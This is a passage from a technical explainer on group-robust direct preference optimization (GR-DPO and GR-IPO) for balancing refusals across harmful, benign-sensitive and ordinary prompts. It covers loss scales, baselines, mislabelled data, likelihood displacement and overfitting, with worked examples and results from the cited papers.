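Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a version that draws the groups with equal probability and drops the factor N/N_g. With three groups, a third of the steps would use benign-sensitive pairs, and each of the 200 pairs would come up about 17 times in 10,000 steps instead of once, which gives the model more chances to memorize them. They call drawing groups in proportion to their size the most numerically stable of the schemes they studied, but they report no experiment comparing it with equal-probability drawing. The factor N/N_g never exceeded about 8 in their data, so their experience is weak evidence about a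 factor of 50.

### GR-IPO and the scale of the loss

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. Ramesh and colleagues explain why this causes trouble with limited data. If a dataset records one choice for each prompt, it looks as though people always prefer that response, and the model can fit this only by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero. A larger β does not prevent it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative by Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a target instead:

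loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5. The balloon pair from the first example has a margin of 6, so its loss would be 1, and further training would reduce the margin toward 5. GR-IPO uses this loss instead of the DPO loss in the worst-group objective.

When the model is linear in its parameters, GR-IPO needs no gradient steps for the model. For any given weights, the best parameters come from a weighted regression:

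θ = (1/(2β)) (SᵀWS)⁻¹ SᵀW1

Each row of S is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. W is a diagonal matrix with q_g/N_g for each pair, and 1 is a column of ones. The algorithm alternates between updating the weights from the full group losses and solving this regression.

The two losses have very different scales, and how much the weights change depends on the loss times the step size. This table shows the settings that Ramesh and colleagues used. I calculated the loss at zero margin from the formulas, and the last column multiplies it by the step size.

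| Run | β | Loss at zero margin | Step size η_q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-DPO, synthetic data | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| GR-IPO, synthetic data | 0.1 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| GR-IPO, opinion surveys | 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.0000005 | 0.00125 |

A developer can't reuse a step size chosen for one loss with the other. With the DPO loss and the step size from the survey run, a group whose loss was 0.7 higher than another's would gain only about 1 percent in weight relative to that group over 30,000 steps. The run would look like GR-DPO, but its weights would stay almost fixed.

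### Mixing the worst group with the average

Improving the worst group can make the best group worse. A model with safety training is often best on the harmful group, so that cost could take the form of more harmful compliance. Ramesh and colleagues offer an objective that blends the worst-group loss with the average:

loss = (1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g + χ max_g L_g

The developer sets χ between 0 and 1 and chooses the fixed weights μ_g. The first term is the ordinary average over pairs if each μ_g is the group's share of the data, or the average over groups if all the μ_g are equal. Each group's weight in training is (1 − χ)μ_g + χq_g, so it is always at least (1 − χ)μ_g.

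With χ = 0.5 and equal μ_g, the weights after five updates in the worked example are 0.219, 0.470 and 0.310 instead of 0.106, 0.607 and 0.287. The harmful group's weight can't go below 0.167, however low its loss is. A developer who wanted more protection could raise that group's μ_g to 0.6, which would keep its weight at or above 0.3.

The only test of this objective used GR-IPO on synthetic data, with values of χ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At χ = 0, the method was size-weighted IPO, which weights each pair in inverse proportion to the size of its group. As χ rose, the worst-group loss fell and the average loss rose, as expected. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ for a particular application.

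### The convergence result and its conditions

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches the lowest value that the model can achieve, with an expected gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The full bound from the proof is

gap ≤ 2 √(10 · (N / min_g N_g) · (B_Θ² B_∇² + K B_l² ln K) / T)

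Here K is the number of groups, and B_Θ, B_∇ and B_l are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. The factor for the smallest group, N / min_g N_g, is 50 in the hypothetical training set and would be 3 if the three groups were the same size. By this bound, the uneven set needs about 17 times as many steps for the same guarantee. When groups are drawn evenly, the bound in the proof is the same except that K replaces N / min_g N_g, so the factor is 3 for three groups of any size.

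The result requires a loss that is non-negative, bounded and convex in the parameters. With a convex loss, a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The paper shows that the DPO loss meets these conditions when the developer trains only the last layer of the network, because h is then a linear function of the parameters. The same assumption guarantees that the game has a Nash equilibrium. If the developer trains the whole network, the loss is not convex and the guarantee no longer applies. The survey experiment adjusted all the layers, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

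The proof for the last-layer case treats a response as one choice from a list, with a single set of probabilities. That fits a survey answer that is a single letter. But when a language model writes a paragraph, it rescales its probabilities at every word, and those rescaling terms don't cancel between a short apology and a long answer. The margin h is then no longer linear in the last layer's parameters, and the loss need not be convex. So the theorem shows that the algorithm is sound in a simple setting, but it doesn't guarantee that training on refusals will converge.

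The theorem also concerns the average of the parameters over all the steps, whereas the algorithm returns the parameters from the last one.

### Tests on two synthetic groups

In Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic experiments, each prompt is a point in a square, and there are eight possible responses. A response's reward is a weighted sum of four features, with weights of 1, 3, 1 and 3 for one group and 3, 1, 3 and 1 for the other. The model has only four parameters for both groups, so its fit is a compromise between them. Each run used 300 preference pairs, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

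The experiments compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with plain DPO and IPO and with size-weighted versions of both. There were three scenarios:

- **Size:** one group had 20 percent of the pairs and the other 80 percent.
- **Difficulty:** the groups were the same size, but the pairs in one compared responses that were far apart while the pairs in the other compared responses that were close together and so harder to rank.
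- **Both:** the groups differed in size and in difficulty.

GR-DPO and GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than the alternatives whether the groups differed in size, difficulty or both. Their advantage over size-weighting was small when only size differed, since size-weighting already corrects for that. When only difficulty differed, size-weighting had no effect, because it is the same as plain training when groups are equal in size. The advantage was large when both differed, which is the most likely situation for refusals, where the benign-sensitive group tends to be both small and hard.

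Ramesh and colleagues report in their main text that the robust methods consistently did better, but their appendix has exceptions. They repeated the experiments with two other arrangements of the features. In one, the features were identical for both groups, so the model couldn't tell the groups apart. When the groups differed only in size, GR-IPO matched but did not beat size-weighted IPO. When they differed in difficulty, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO but a higher reward error, which is the reward lost by picking the response the model ranks highest instead of the best one. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in the same tests.

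### Opinion surveys from five countries

The only test on a language model used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions that lists the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used the answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The prompt named the country, and the model had to reply with the letter of an answer.

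They first trained Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, for one pass over the data to give each country's most popular answer, and used the result as the reference policy. They then made preference pairs in which the most popular answer was preferred to another picked at random, and trained with either plain IPO or GR-IPO. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They split the data into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing, and averaged the results over five seeds. Each run took three to five hours on one A100 graphics processor.

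GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, a smaller gap between the best and worst countries, and higher accuracy on the worst country. The paper plots these results but gives no table. The test sets were small, with roughly 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan, so a single question changes a country's accuracy by one to three percentage points.

The paper reports two kinds of accuracy. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the margin is positive, while log-probability accuracy counts it as correct only if the preferred answer is now the more probable one. The balloon pair, with its margin of 6, would be correct by reward accuracy but not by log-probability accuracy, because the apology is still far more likely than the instructions. Log-probability accuracy therefore matters more to a developer working on refusals. GR-IPO did better than IPO on the worst country by both measures.

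GR-IPO raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which had the highest losses and were also the least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, 28 percent of the total, and size-weighting would have cut its weight to 20 percent. This suggests the worst groups were hard for the model to learn, not short of data.

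The experiment did not include size-weighted IPO or any other fixed weighting, so it can't show that adjusting the weights during training was necessary. The two methods also had different training schedules. The best learning rate for GR-IPO was twice that for IPO. GR-IPO lowered its learning rate when the worst-group loss stopped improving, while IPO lowered it when the average group loss stopped improving. Some of GR-IPO's gain on the worst country may come from the difference in schedules.

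The survey task also differs greatly from refusals, because every response was one letter and no answer was dangerous. Ramesh and colleagues propose using their method for helpful and harmful data, truthful and unanswerable questions, and subjects such as mathematics and physics, but they tested none of these. They also assume the developer already knows the groups. If not, they suggest finding them by clustering the data or consulting experts.

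### Separate reward models and later work

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same goal but uses the older kind of RLHF. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it learns a separate reward model for each group of people, then trains the language model to maximize reward for the group with the lowest reward. GR-DPO does not use reward models and applies the group weights directly to the preference pairs.

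Applied to refusals, the older approach would need three reward models and a reinforcement-learning stage, which means more work and more chances for error. Its advantage is that a reward model can score whatever the language model writes during training, so an apology in reply to a question about weeds would lower the score at once. GR-DPO trains only on the responses in its fixed pairs. But the scores from separate reward models are hard to compare. Preference pairs determine only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so one group's rewards could be lowest just because of where its scale starts. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on refusals.

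GR-DPO itself seems to have had little follow-up work. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, has a short entry on it. The entry adds a penalty to the objective for moving away from the reference policy, which the original doesn't have because its margin h already includes the reference policy. The entry also reports a result for the method on a benchmark called Open-Opinions, but neither the preprint nor the conference version of the original paper includes this test, so readers should disregard that result.

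*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also applies distributionally robust optimization to DPO, but it addresses shifts between the preferences in the training data and those of real users. Its two algorithms use different measures of the distance between distributions. The paper does not replicate GR-DPO, so the case for adjusting group weights during preference training still rests mainly on the synthetic groups and the five-country survey.

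## Making the losses of different groups comparable

GR-DPO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. That helps with refusals only if the model also behaves worst on that group. With the DPO loss, the model can easily behave worst on a different group.

### Every group starts at the same loss

Every pair starts DPO with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, because the model is identical to the reference policy. A reference policy might refuse two-thirds of the benign-sensitive prompts and none of the ordinary ones, and both groups would still start at 0.693. If the developer calculates the weights from full group averages, the first update multiplies every group's weight by the same number, which leaves the weighting unchanged. GR-IPO has the same problem, because every pair starts with a loss of 1/(4β²).

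The reference policy's initial preference between the two responses continues to matter during training. The trained model's lead for the preferred response (its log-probability minus that of the rejected response) equals the reference policy's lead plus h, but the loss depends only on h. The table shows three invented pairs, with β = 0.1 and leads in nats (natural-log units).

| Pair | Lead in the reference policy | Margin h | Loss | Lead after training |
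|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 0.313 | 20 |
| Benign-sensitive | −20 | 20 | 0.127 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 15 | 3 | 0.554 | 18 |

The benign-sensitive pair has the lowest loss, yet the model has only just become indifferent between helping and refusing. The ordinary pair has the highest loss, although the model already favoured the better answer before training. If these pairs were typical of their groups, GR-DPO would move weight to the ordinary group. Changing β wouldn't help, because β scales the margin needed for a given loss by the same factor in every group.

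The lead after training is only a rough guide to how often a model refuses. Stock apologies are so probable compared with any particular answer that even a model that answers nine times out of ten may have a negative lead.

### Disagreement among labellers

Suppose a share p of labellers prefer one response to the other, and the preference data reflect that split. The average loss on the pair is then

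−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

This is lowest when σ(βh) = p, and its value there is

floor = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

No model can have a lower expected loss on new comparisons of that pair. The floor is 0.056 if 99 percent of labellers agree, 0.325 if 90 percent agree and 0.611 if 70 percent agree. (A large model can get below the floor on its training pairs by memorizing the labels.)

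A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable on that group. The next table also uses invented numbers. The weights start equal, the step size is 0.5, and the losses stay the same for 20 updates.

| Group | Agreement | Floor | Loss | Excess loss | Weight, using loss | Weight, using excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99% | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
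| Benign-sensitive | 90% | 0.325 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.611 | 0.620 | 0.009 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Weighting the groups by their loss gives the ordinary group two-thirds of the weight, though further training could lower its loss by only 0.009. Training could lower the benign-sensitive group's loss by 25 times as much.

In refusal data, the loss floor, meaning the lowest loss a model can reach, is likely to differ between groups because the groups get their labels in different ways. In the harmful and benign-sensitive groups, a rule usually decides which response wins, so the labels are consistent and the floor is close to zero. In the ordinary group, both responses try to help and people often disagree about which is better, so the floor is higher.

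At the floor, the model's implied preference σ(βh) matches the split among labellers, so there is nothing left to learn from that pair. DPO doesn't always reach this floor. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on generated opinions and movie reviews and found that it failed to match the mix of views within a group.

### Mislabelled prompts

A prompt in the wrong group also raises the loss, and in this case extra weight is harmful. Suppose 5 percent of the benign-sensitive pairs are harmful requests that a lenient judge misclassified, so their preferred response is full compliance. A model that has learned to tell the two kinds apart might have a margin of 20 on the correct pairs and −20 on the mislabelled ones. With β = 0.1, the group's average loss is then 0.23, compared with 0.13 without the errors. If the model becomes more confident and the margins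 grow to 60 and −60, the average rises to 0.30, even though the loss on the correct pairs is almost zero. GR-DPO would then raise the group's weight, which pushes the model to comply with the harmful requests.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups: 450 examples with a fifth of the labels flipped, 450 clean examples and another 100 clean examples. The loss on the noisy group stayed the highest, so group DRO trained on that group alone. Group DRO's worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method. They saw the same trend with a neural network that recognized handwritten digits.

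Their method favours the group whose update would most reduce the average loss over all groups. This protects against a noisy group, but it may work badly for refusals. Updates that make the model answer harmless questions that sound alarming may raise the loss on harmful prompts, so the benign-sensitive group could lose weight because of the same conflict that makes it need attention.

Related methods that give extra weight to individual high-loss examples have the same weakness. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that one such method did badly on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, even when few labels were flipped at random. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that the same method struggled on two image datasets.

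However, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that giving extra weight to high-loss examples when training image classifiers still did better than giving it to random examples when 10 or 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled examples vary erratically between passes over the data, while examples from neglected groups have consistently high losses. But the wrong labels in that test were random. A judge that lets harmful prompts through makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, always in one group, so the effect on that group's loss would also be consistent.

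A small set of checked prompts offers some protection against wrong labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a trusted set with group labels to guide the weights of the other examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 percent of the labels outside the trusted set were wrong, because almost all the mislabelled minority examples got weights near zero. This test was also on image classifiers. For refusals, a developer could have people check a few hundred held-out prompts and calculate the group losses on those.

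### Subtracting a baseline

The direct remedy for unequal floors is to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss and subtract it before updating the weights. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) did this for ordinary text prediction. They wanted a model trained mostly on news, with some Yelp reviews, to do well on the reviews. News is harder to predict, so even the best possible model has a higher loss on it. Without the subtraction, training focused almost entirely on the news, and the model did poorly on the reviews.

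They estimated each topic's baseline with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model predicts poorly, but that doesn't matter if it overestimates the lowest achievable loss by about the same amount on every topic, because only the differences between groups affect the weights. When reviews made up 10 percent of the training text, ordinary training gave a perplexity of 43 on reviews (lower is better), and a model trained only on reviews reached 32. Their method improved on ordinary training by 5.5 points.

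Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call excess loss "regret" and minimize the worst group's regret. They use two sources of numbers to illustrate how this differs from minimizing the worst group's loss. One source always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same guess for both sources, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

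| Guess | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, which raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21 and lowers it on the random source by 0.03. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where regret makes the worse choice, and it carries over to refusals uncomfortably well. Here it is with group names added and their small constant set to 0.01:

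| Model | Harmful loss | Benign-sensitive loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Regret selects B, even though C is almost as good on harmful prompts and far better on benign-sensitive ones. The cause is A, whose zero loss on harmful prompts becomes the baseline for that group. A model trained only on harmful pairs could likewise reach a very low loss by refusing everything, and measured against that baseline, any useful model would have a large excess loss on harmful prompts.

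Estimating baselines also takes extra compute and data. The algorithm in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) runs a separate optimization for each distribution to estimate its lowest loss, so three groups would need three DPO runs in addition to the main one. The estimates have to come from held-out pairs, since a model can memorize its training pairs. If a developer holds out 40 of 200 benign-sensitive pairs and individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the baseline has a standard error of 0.16, which is most of the 0.225 excess loss in the example above.

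Having several people label a sample of pairs and calculating the floor from their agreement is cheaper, but two mistakes can make the floor too high. The first is to use the agreement rate as p, the probability that each labeller picks a given response. Two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a measured agreement of 82 percent corresponds to p = 0.9 and a floor of 0.325, while using p = 0.82 gives 0.47. The second is to average agreement over a group before calculating the floor. If labellers are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the average p is 0.75, which gives a floor of 0.56 instead of the true 0.35.

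He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, avoid separate training runs by estimating excess loss from gradients. Their reasoning is that a group's gradient shrinks as the model approaches the lowest loss on that group, however high that lowest loss is. Their estimate for a group with gradient g is

excess loss ≈ Σ_j g_j² / √(sum of all g_j² so far)

where j runs over the model's parameters. They put this estimate into the same kind of exponential weight update that GR-DPO uses. They report better results than earlier weighting methods when some tasks have noisy labels, but their experiments covered standard multi-task benchmarks, not preference pairs.

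The estimate needs a running total for every trained parameter in every group, which is manageable with LoRA. Small groups are a bigger concern. In a batch with only one or two benign-sensitive pairs, noise makes the gradient large even if the model can't improve on that group, so the estimate would put the group further from its floor than it is.

### Targets, limits and measured refusal rates

A developer can also set a target loss for each group without estimating the lowest loss that group can reach, then update the group weights using the loss minus the target. This takes no extra computation. But the target may be impossible to reach, in which case the group gains weight indefinitely.

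Limiting how far the group weights can move reduces the damage from a bad comparison of losses. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends worst-group DPO to protect against shifts within groups as well as between them. Its objective has no per-group baseline, but it keeps the group weights within a set distance of the groups' shares of the data. If the limit is 0.1, at most 10 percentage points of weight can move between groups. This prevents a noisy group from dominating training, but it also means that a benign-sensitive group with 2 percent of the data can never have a weight above 12 percent.

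The most direct approach is to drop the loss from the weight update and use behaviour. Let r_g be a measured failure rate, such as the share of benign-sensitive prompts that the model refuses or the share of harmful prompts that it answers as asked, and let t_g be the rate the developer will tolerate. The update becomes

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q (r_g − t_g))

followed by the usual rescaling. If the model refuses 25 percent of benign-sensitive prompts against a target of 5 percent, and complies with 4 percent of harmful ones against a target of 2 percent, weight moves to the benign-sensitive group. A developer who considers harmful compliance ten times as bad as over-refusal can multiply the harmful group's gap by ten.

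The developer has to pause training regularly to generate and classify responses. With 200 held-out prompts per group, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for a rate of 25 percent and 1.4 points for a rate of 4 percent, so the harmful group's gap of 2 points is barely distinguishable from noise. Ordinary prompts rarely draw refusals, so that group needs another measure, such as graded answer quality. Ramesh and colleagues' convergence result wouldn't apply, because the group weights would no longer depend on the quantity that training minimizes.

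This approach also assumes that training harder on a group improves the model's behaviour on it. With DPO, it can do the opposite.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose that, for a harmful prompt, the preferred refusal explains its reasons and the rejected refusal is curt. Training lowers the log-probability of the explained refusal from −30 to −36, and that of the curt one from −12 to −38. The margin is 20 and the loss has dropped to 0.127, though both refusals are less likely. If training also makes similar refusals less likely, other responses must become more likely, and these may include compliance.

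Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They first showed it by training models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The same happened with IPO.

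They then tried to make two models refuse more harmful requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they generated two responses with the model itself. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a separate reward model chose between them. Both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training data contained no helpful answers to harmless questions, so such answers could not have caused the drop.

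If this happened to the harmful group in GR-DPO, the group's loss would fall as harmful compliance rose, so its weight would shrink. Setting the weights by refusal rates could make matters worse, because each drop in refusals would raise the group's weight and lead to more of the training that caused the drop.

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose two responses look alike to the model. They measure this with a score called CHES, which uses the hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes before it predicts each next word. If P is the sum of these over the preferred response and R is the sum over the rejected one, then

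CHES = P · R − |P|²

A higher score means that the two responses in a pair are more similar and that the preferred one's probability drops more. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on either of those higher-scoring kinds of pair lowered the refusal rate.

When the researchers kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models caused no displacement.

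Few developers can spare 85 percent of a small group, but they can avoid writing such pairs. In the harmful group, each pair should contrast a refusal or safe partial help with actual compliance. In the benign-sensitive group, a developer might add pairs that rank a full answer above a hedged one to discourage needless warnings. These pairs carry a similar risk, because both responses are answers and the probability they lose could go to refusals. This is an inference, as Razin and colleagues trained only on unsafe prompts in their refusal experiment.

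The average log-probability of the preferred responses in each group is also worth tracking. A fall is a reason to check refusal rates immediately, though it may be harmless if the probability has moved to equally good responses.

### Imbalance within a pair

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to distrust large margins. They estimate each response's mutual information with the prompt, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word, and take this as a measure of how well the model understands the response. In 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred and rejected responses often had quite different values. The preferred response tended to have the higher value on harmful prompts, and the rejected one on harmless prompts.

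They split the pairs in half at the median difference and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Training on the half with larger differences produced larger margins but a less safe model. Mistral-7B trained on that half scored 1.3 points lower on StrongReject and 4 points lower on the harmful prompts in XSTest.

Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two halves of the margin by separate weights:

λ_w = 2 I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α) for the preferred response and λ_l = 2 I_w^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α) for the rejected one

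Here I_w and I_l are the mutual information of the preferred and rejected responses, and α = 1.5. If the preferred response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the preferred response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48, so training puts more emphasis on making the rejected response less likely. Another factor keeps the overall size of each step the same as in DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe response.

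| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StrongReject | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | XSTest, harmful prompts | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StrongReject | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | XSTest, harmful prompts | 75.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | StrongReject | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | XSTest, harmful prompts | 80.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

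B-DPO beat DPO in every row and took 1.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.5 for DPO. Some of the gains are small. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts, so a 3-point difference is six prompts. For Qwen2, the unequal weights alone raised the StrongReject score by only 1.3 points over DPO. Most of the 8-point gain appeared only when Zhao and colleagues combined the weights with the step-size factor.

The B-DPO evaluation didn't include XSTest's harmless questions, so part of the safety gain could come from refusing more of everything. B-DPO also doesn't make the average losses of different groups easier to compare, because it balances the two responses within a pair.

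## Overfitting and when group weights change the result

Even when group losses are comparable, changing the group weights may hardly change the trained model. The weights matter only when lowering one group's loss raises another's or leaves less training for it. Neither limit applies to a model that can fit every training pair, once it has trained for long enough.

### When a model can fit each prompt separately

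If a model had separate parameters for every prompt, training on one prompt would not affect the others, and the weighted loss would be a sum of independent terms, one per prompt. Multiplying a term by a positive weight doesn't change the margin that minimizes it. For example, if 90 percent of labellers prefer one response and β = 0.1, the best margin is log(9)/0.1, or about 22, whether the group's weight is 0.02 or 0.6.

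Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this for the objective behind DPO, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Let π* be the policy that solves the ordinary problem, and let Z be the factor that rescales its probabilities for each prompt. The objective for group g then becomes

value of group g = β × average over its prompts of [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when π = π*. So π* is the best policy for every group, including the worst one, and for any weighted mixture of groups.

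Their Proposition 2 builds on this result. As worded, it states that putting the worst case into this policy step, with an ordinary reward fit, gives the GR-DPO loss. The proof supports a narrower claim. The optimal policy is the same with or without the worst case in the policy step, so an ordinary reward fit still gives the ordinary DPO loss. The maximum over groups in GR-DPO comes entirely from fitting the reward to the worst group.

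The result also assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt. Real models share parameters between prompts and learn from a limited number of pairs, and their training stops early. Each of these lets the group weights affect the trained policy somewhat.

### Shared parameters and limited training time

In this example, one harmful pair and one benign-sensitive pair contain the same alarming word, and β = 1. The harmful pair has a weight of 0.9 and the benign-sensitive pair a weight of 0.1, in proportion to the 1,800 harmful and 200 benign-sensitive pairs in the hypothetical training set.

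Suppose first that the model has one adjustable number, v, which is its tendency to refuse when the word appears. The margin is v on the harmful pair and −v on the benign-sensitive one. The weighted loss is lowest at v = log 9, where the harmful loss is 0.11 and the benign-sensitive loss is 2.30. With equal weights, v stays at zero and both losses stay at 0.69. The weights therefore determine where v settles, however long training lasts.

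Adding a second number u that responds to the intent of the request makes the margins u + v and u − v, so both losses can approach zero together. The table shows the results when training follows the gradient in very small steps, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Training time | Harmful loss, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Benign-sensitive loss, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Either loss, equal weights |
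|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

At time 10, the benign-sensitive loss is more than three times as high under the unequal weights as under the equal ones. By time 1,000, all the losses are close to zero. The weights changed how fast the model learned each pair but not the losses it eventually reached.

A large language model is closer to the second case on its training pairs, because it has enough parameters to fit them all. How it handles new prompts depends on whether it fit the pairs by learning about intent or by memorizing them.

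### Evidence from classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues showed the effect on real data. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to label the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, training it with either the average loss or the worst-group loss. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Loss | Worst-group accuracy, training data | Worst-group accuracy, test data | Average accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
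| To convergence | Average | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| To convergence | Worst-group | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Stopped early | Average | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Stopped early | Worst-group | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Worst-group training improved results by about 12 points, but only with early stopping. After full training, both models labelled nearly every training example correctly, so there was no failing group to give more weight. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar benefit on two image datasets but not with BERT.

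The gap between training and test accuracy also differed between groups, at 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest in one of the image experiments with a strong penalty. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and the developer chooses C. With C = 5, the adjustments for the hypothetical training set would be 0.35 for benign-sensitive pairs, 0.12 for harmful ones and 0.06 for ordinary ones.

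Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether group DRO outperforms two much simpler methods. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They tried each method with 50 random combinations of settings on each of four datasets. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not.

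| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The simple methods came close to group DRO or beat it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is because only about 7 percent of MultiNLI pairs, by their count, contain the misleading negation words. Balancing the groups would then correct far more than necessary, while group DRO can adjust more gently. Refusal data may be more like MultiNLI than like the other three datasets, since at most a fifth of the prompts in the hypothetical training set would contain alarming words. A developer therefore can't assume that balancing will do as well as adaptive weights.

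Regularization mattered too. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a weak parameter penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for equal sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding examples. Discarding changes which examples the model has to fit, so it can change the final model even after long training. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding examples can help the worst group in a linear setting with heavy-tailed data.

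Early stopping is not always the right choice. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most training sets had only 800 examples, and group DRO often needed several hundred epochs (passes through the data) to become stable. Group DRO classified more minority examples correctly, but it lowered the model's confidence and sometimes its accuracy on majority groups.

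### When reweighting ends where average training does

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the benefit disappears. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. The results cover both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

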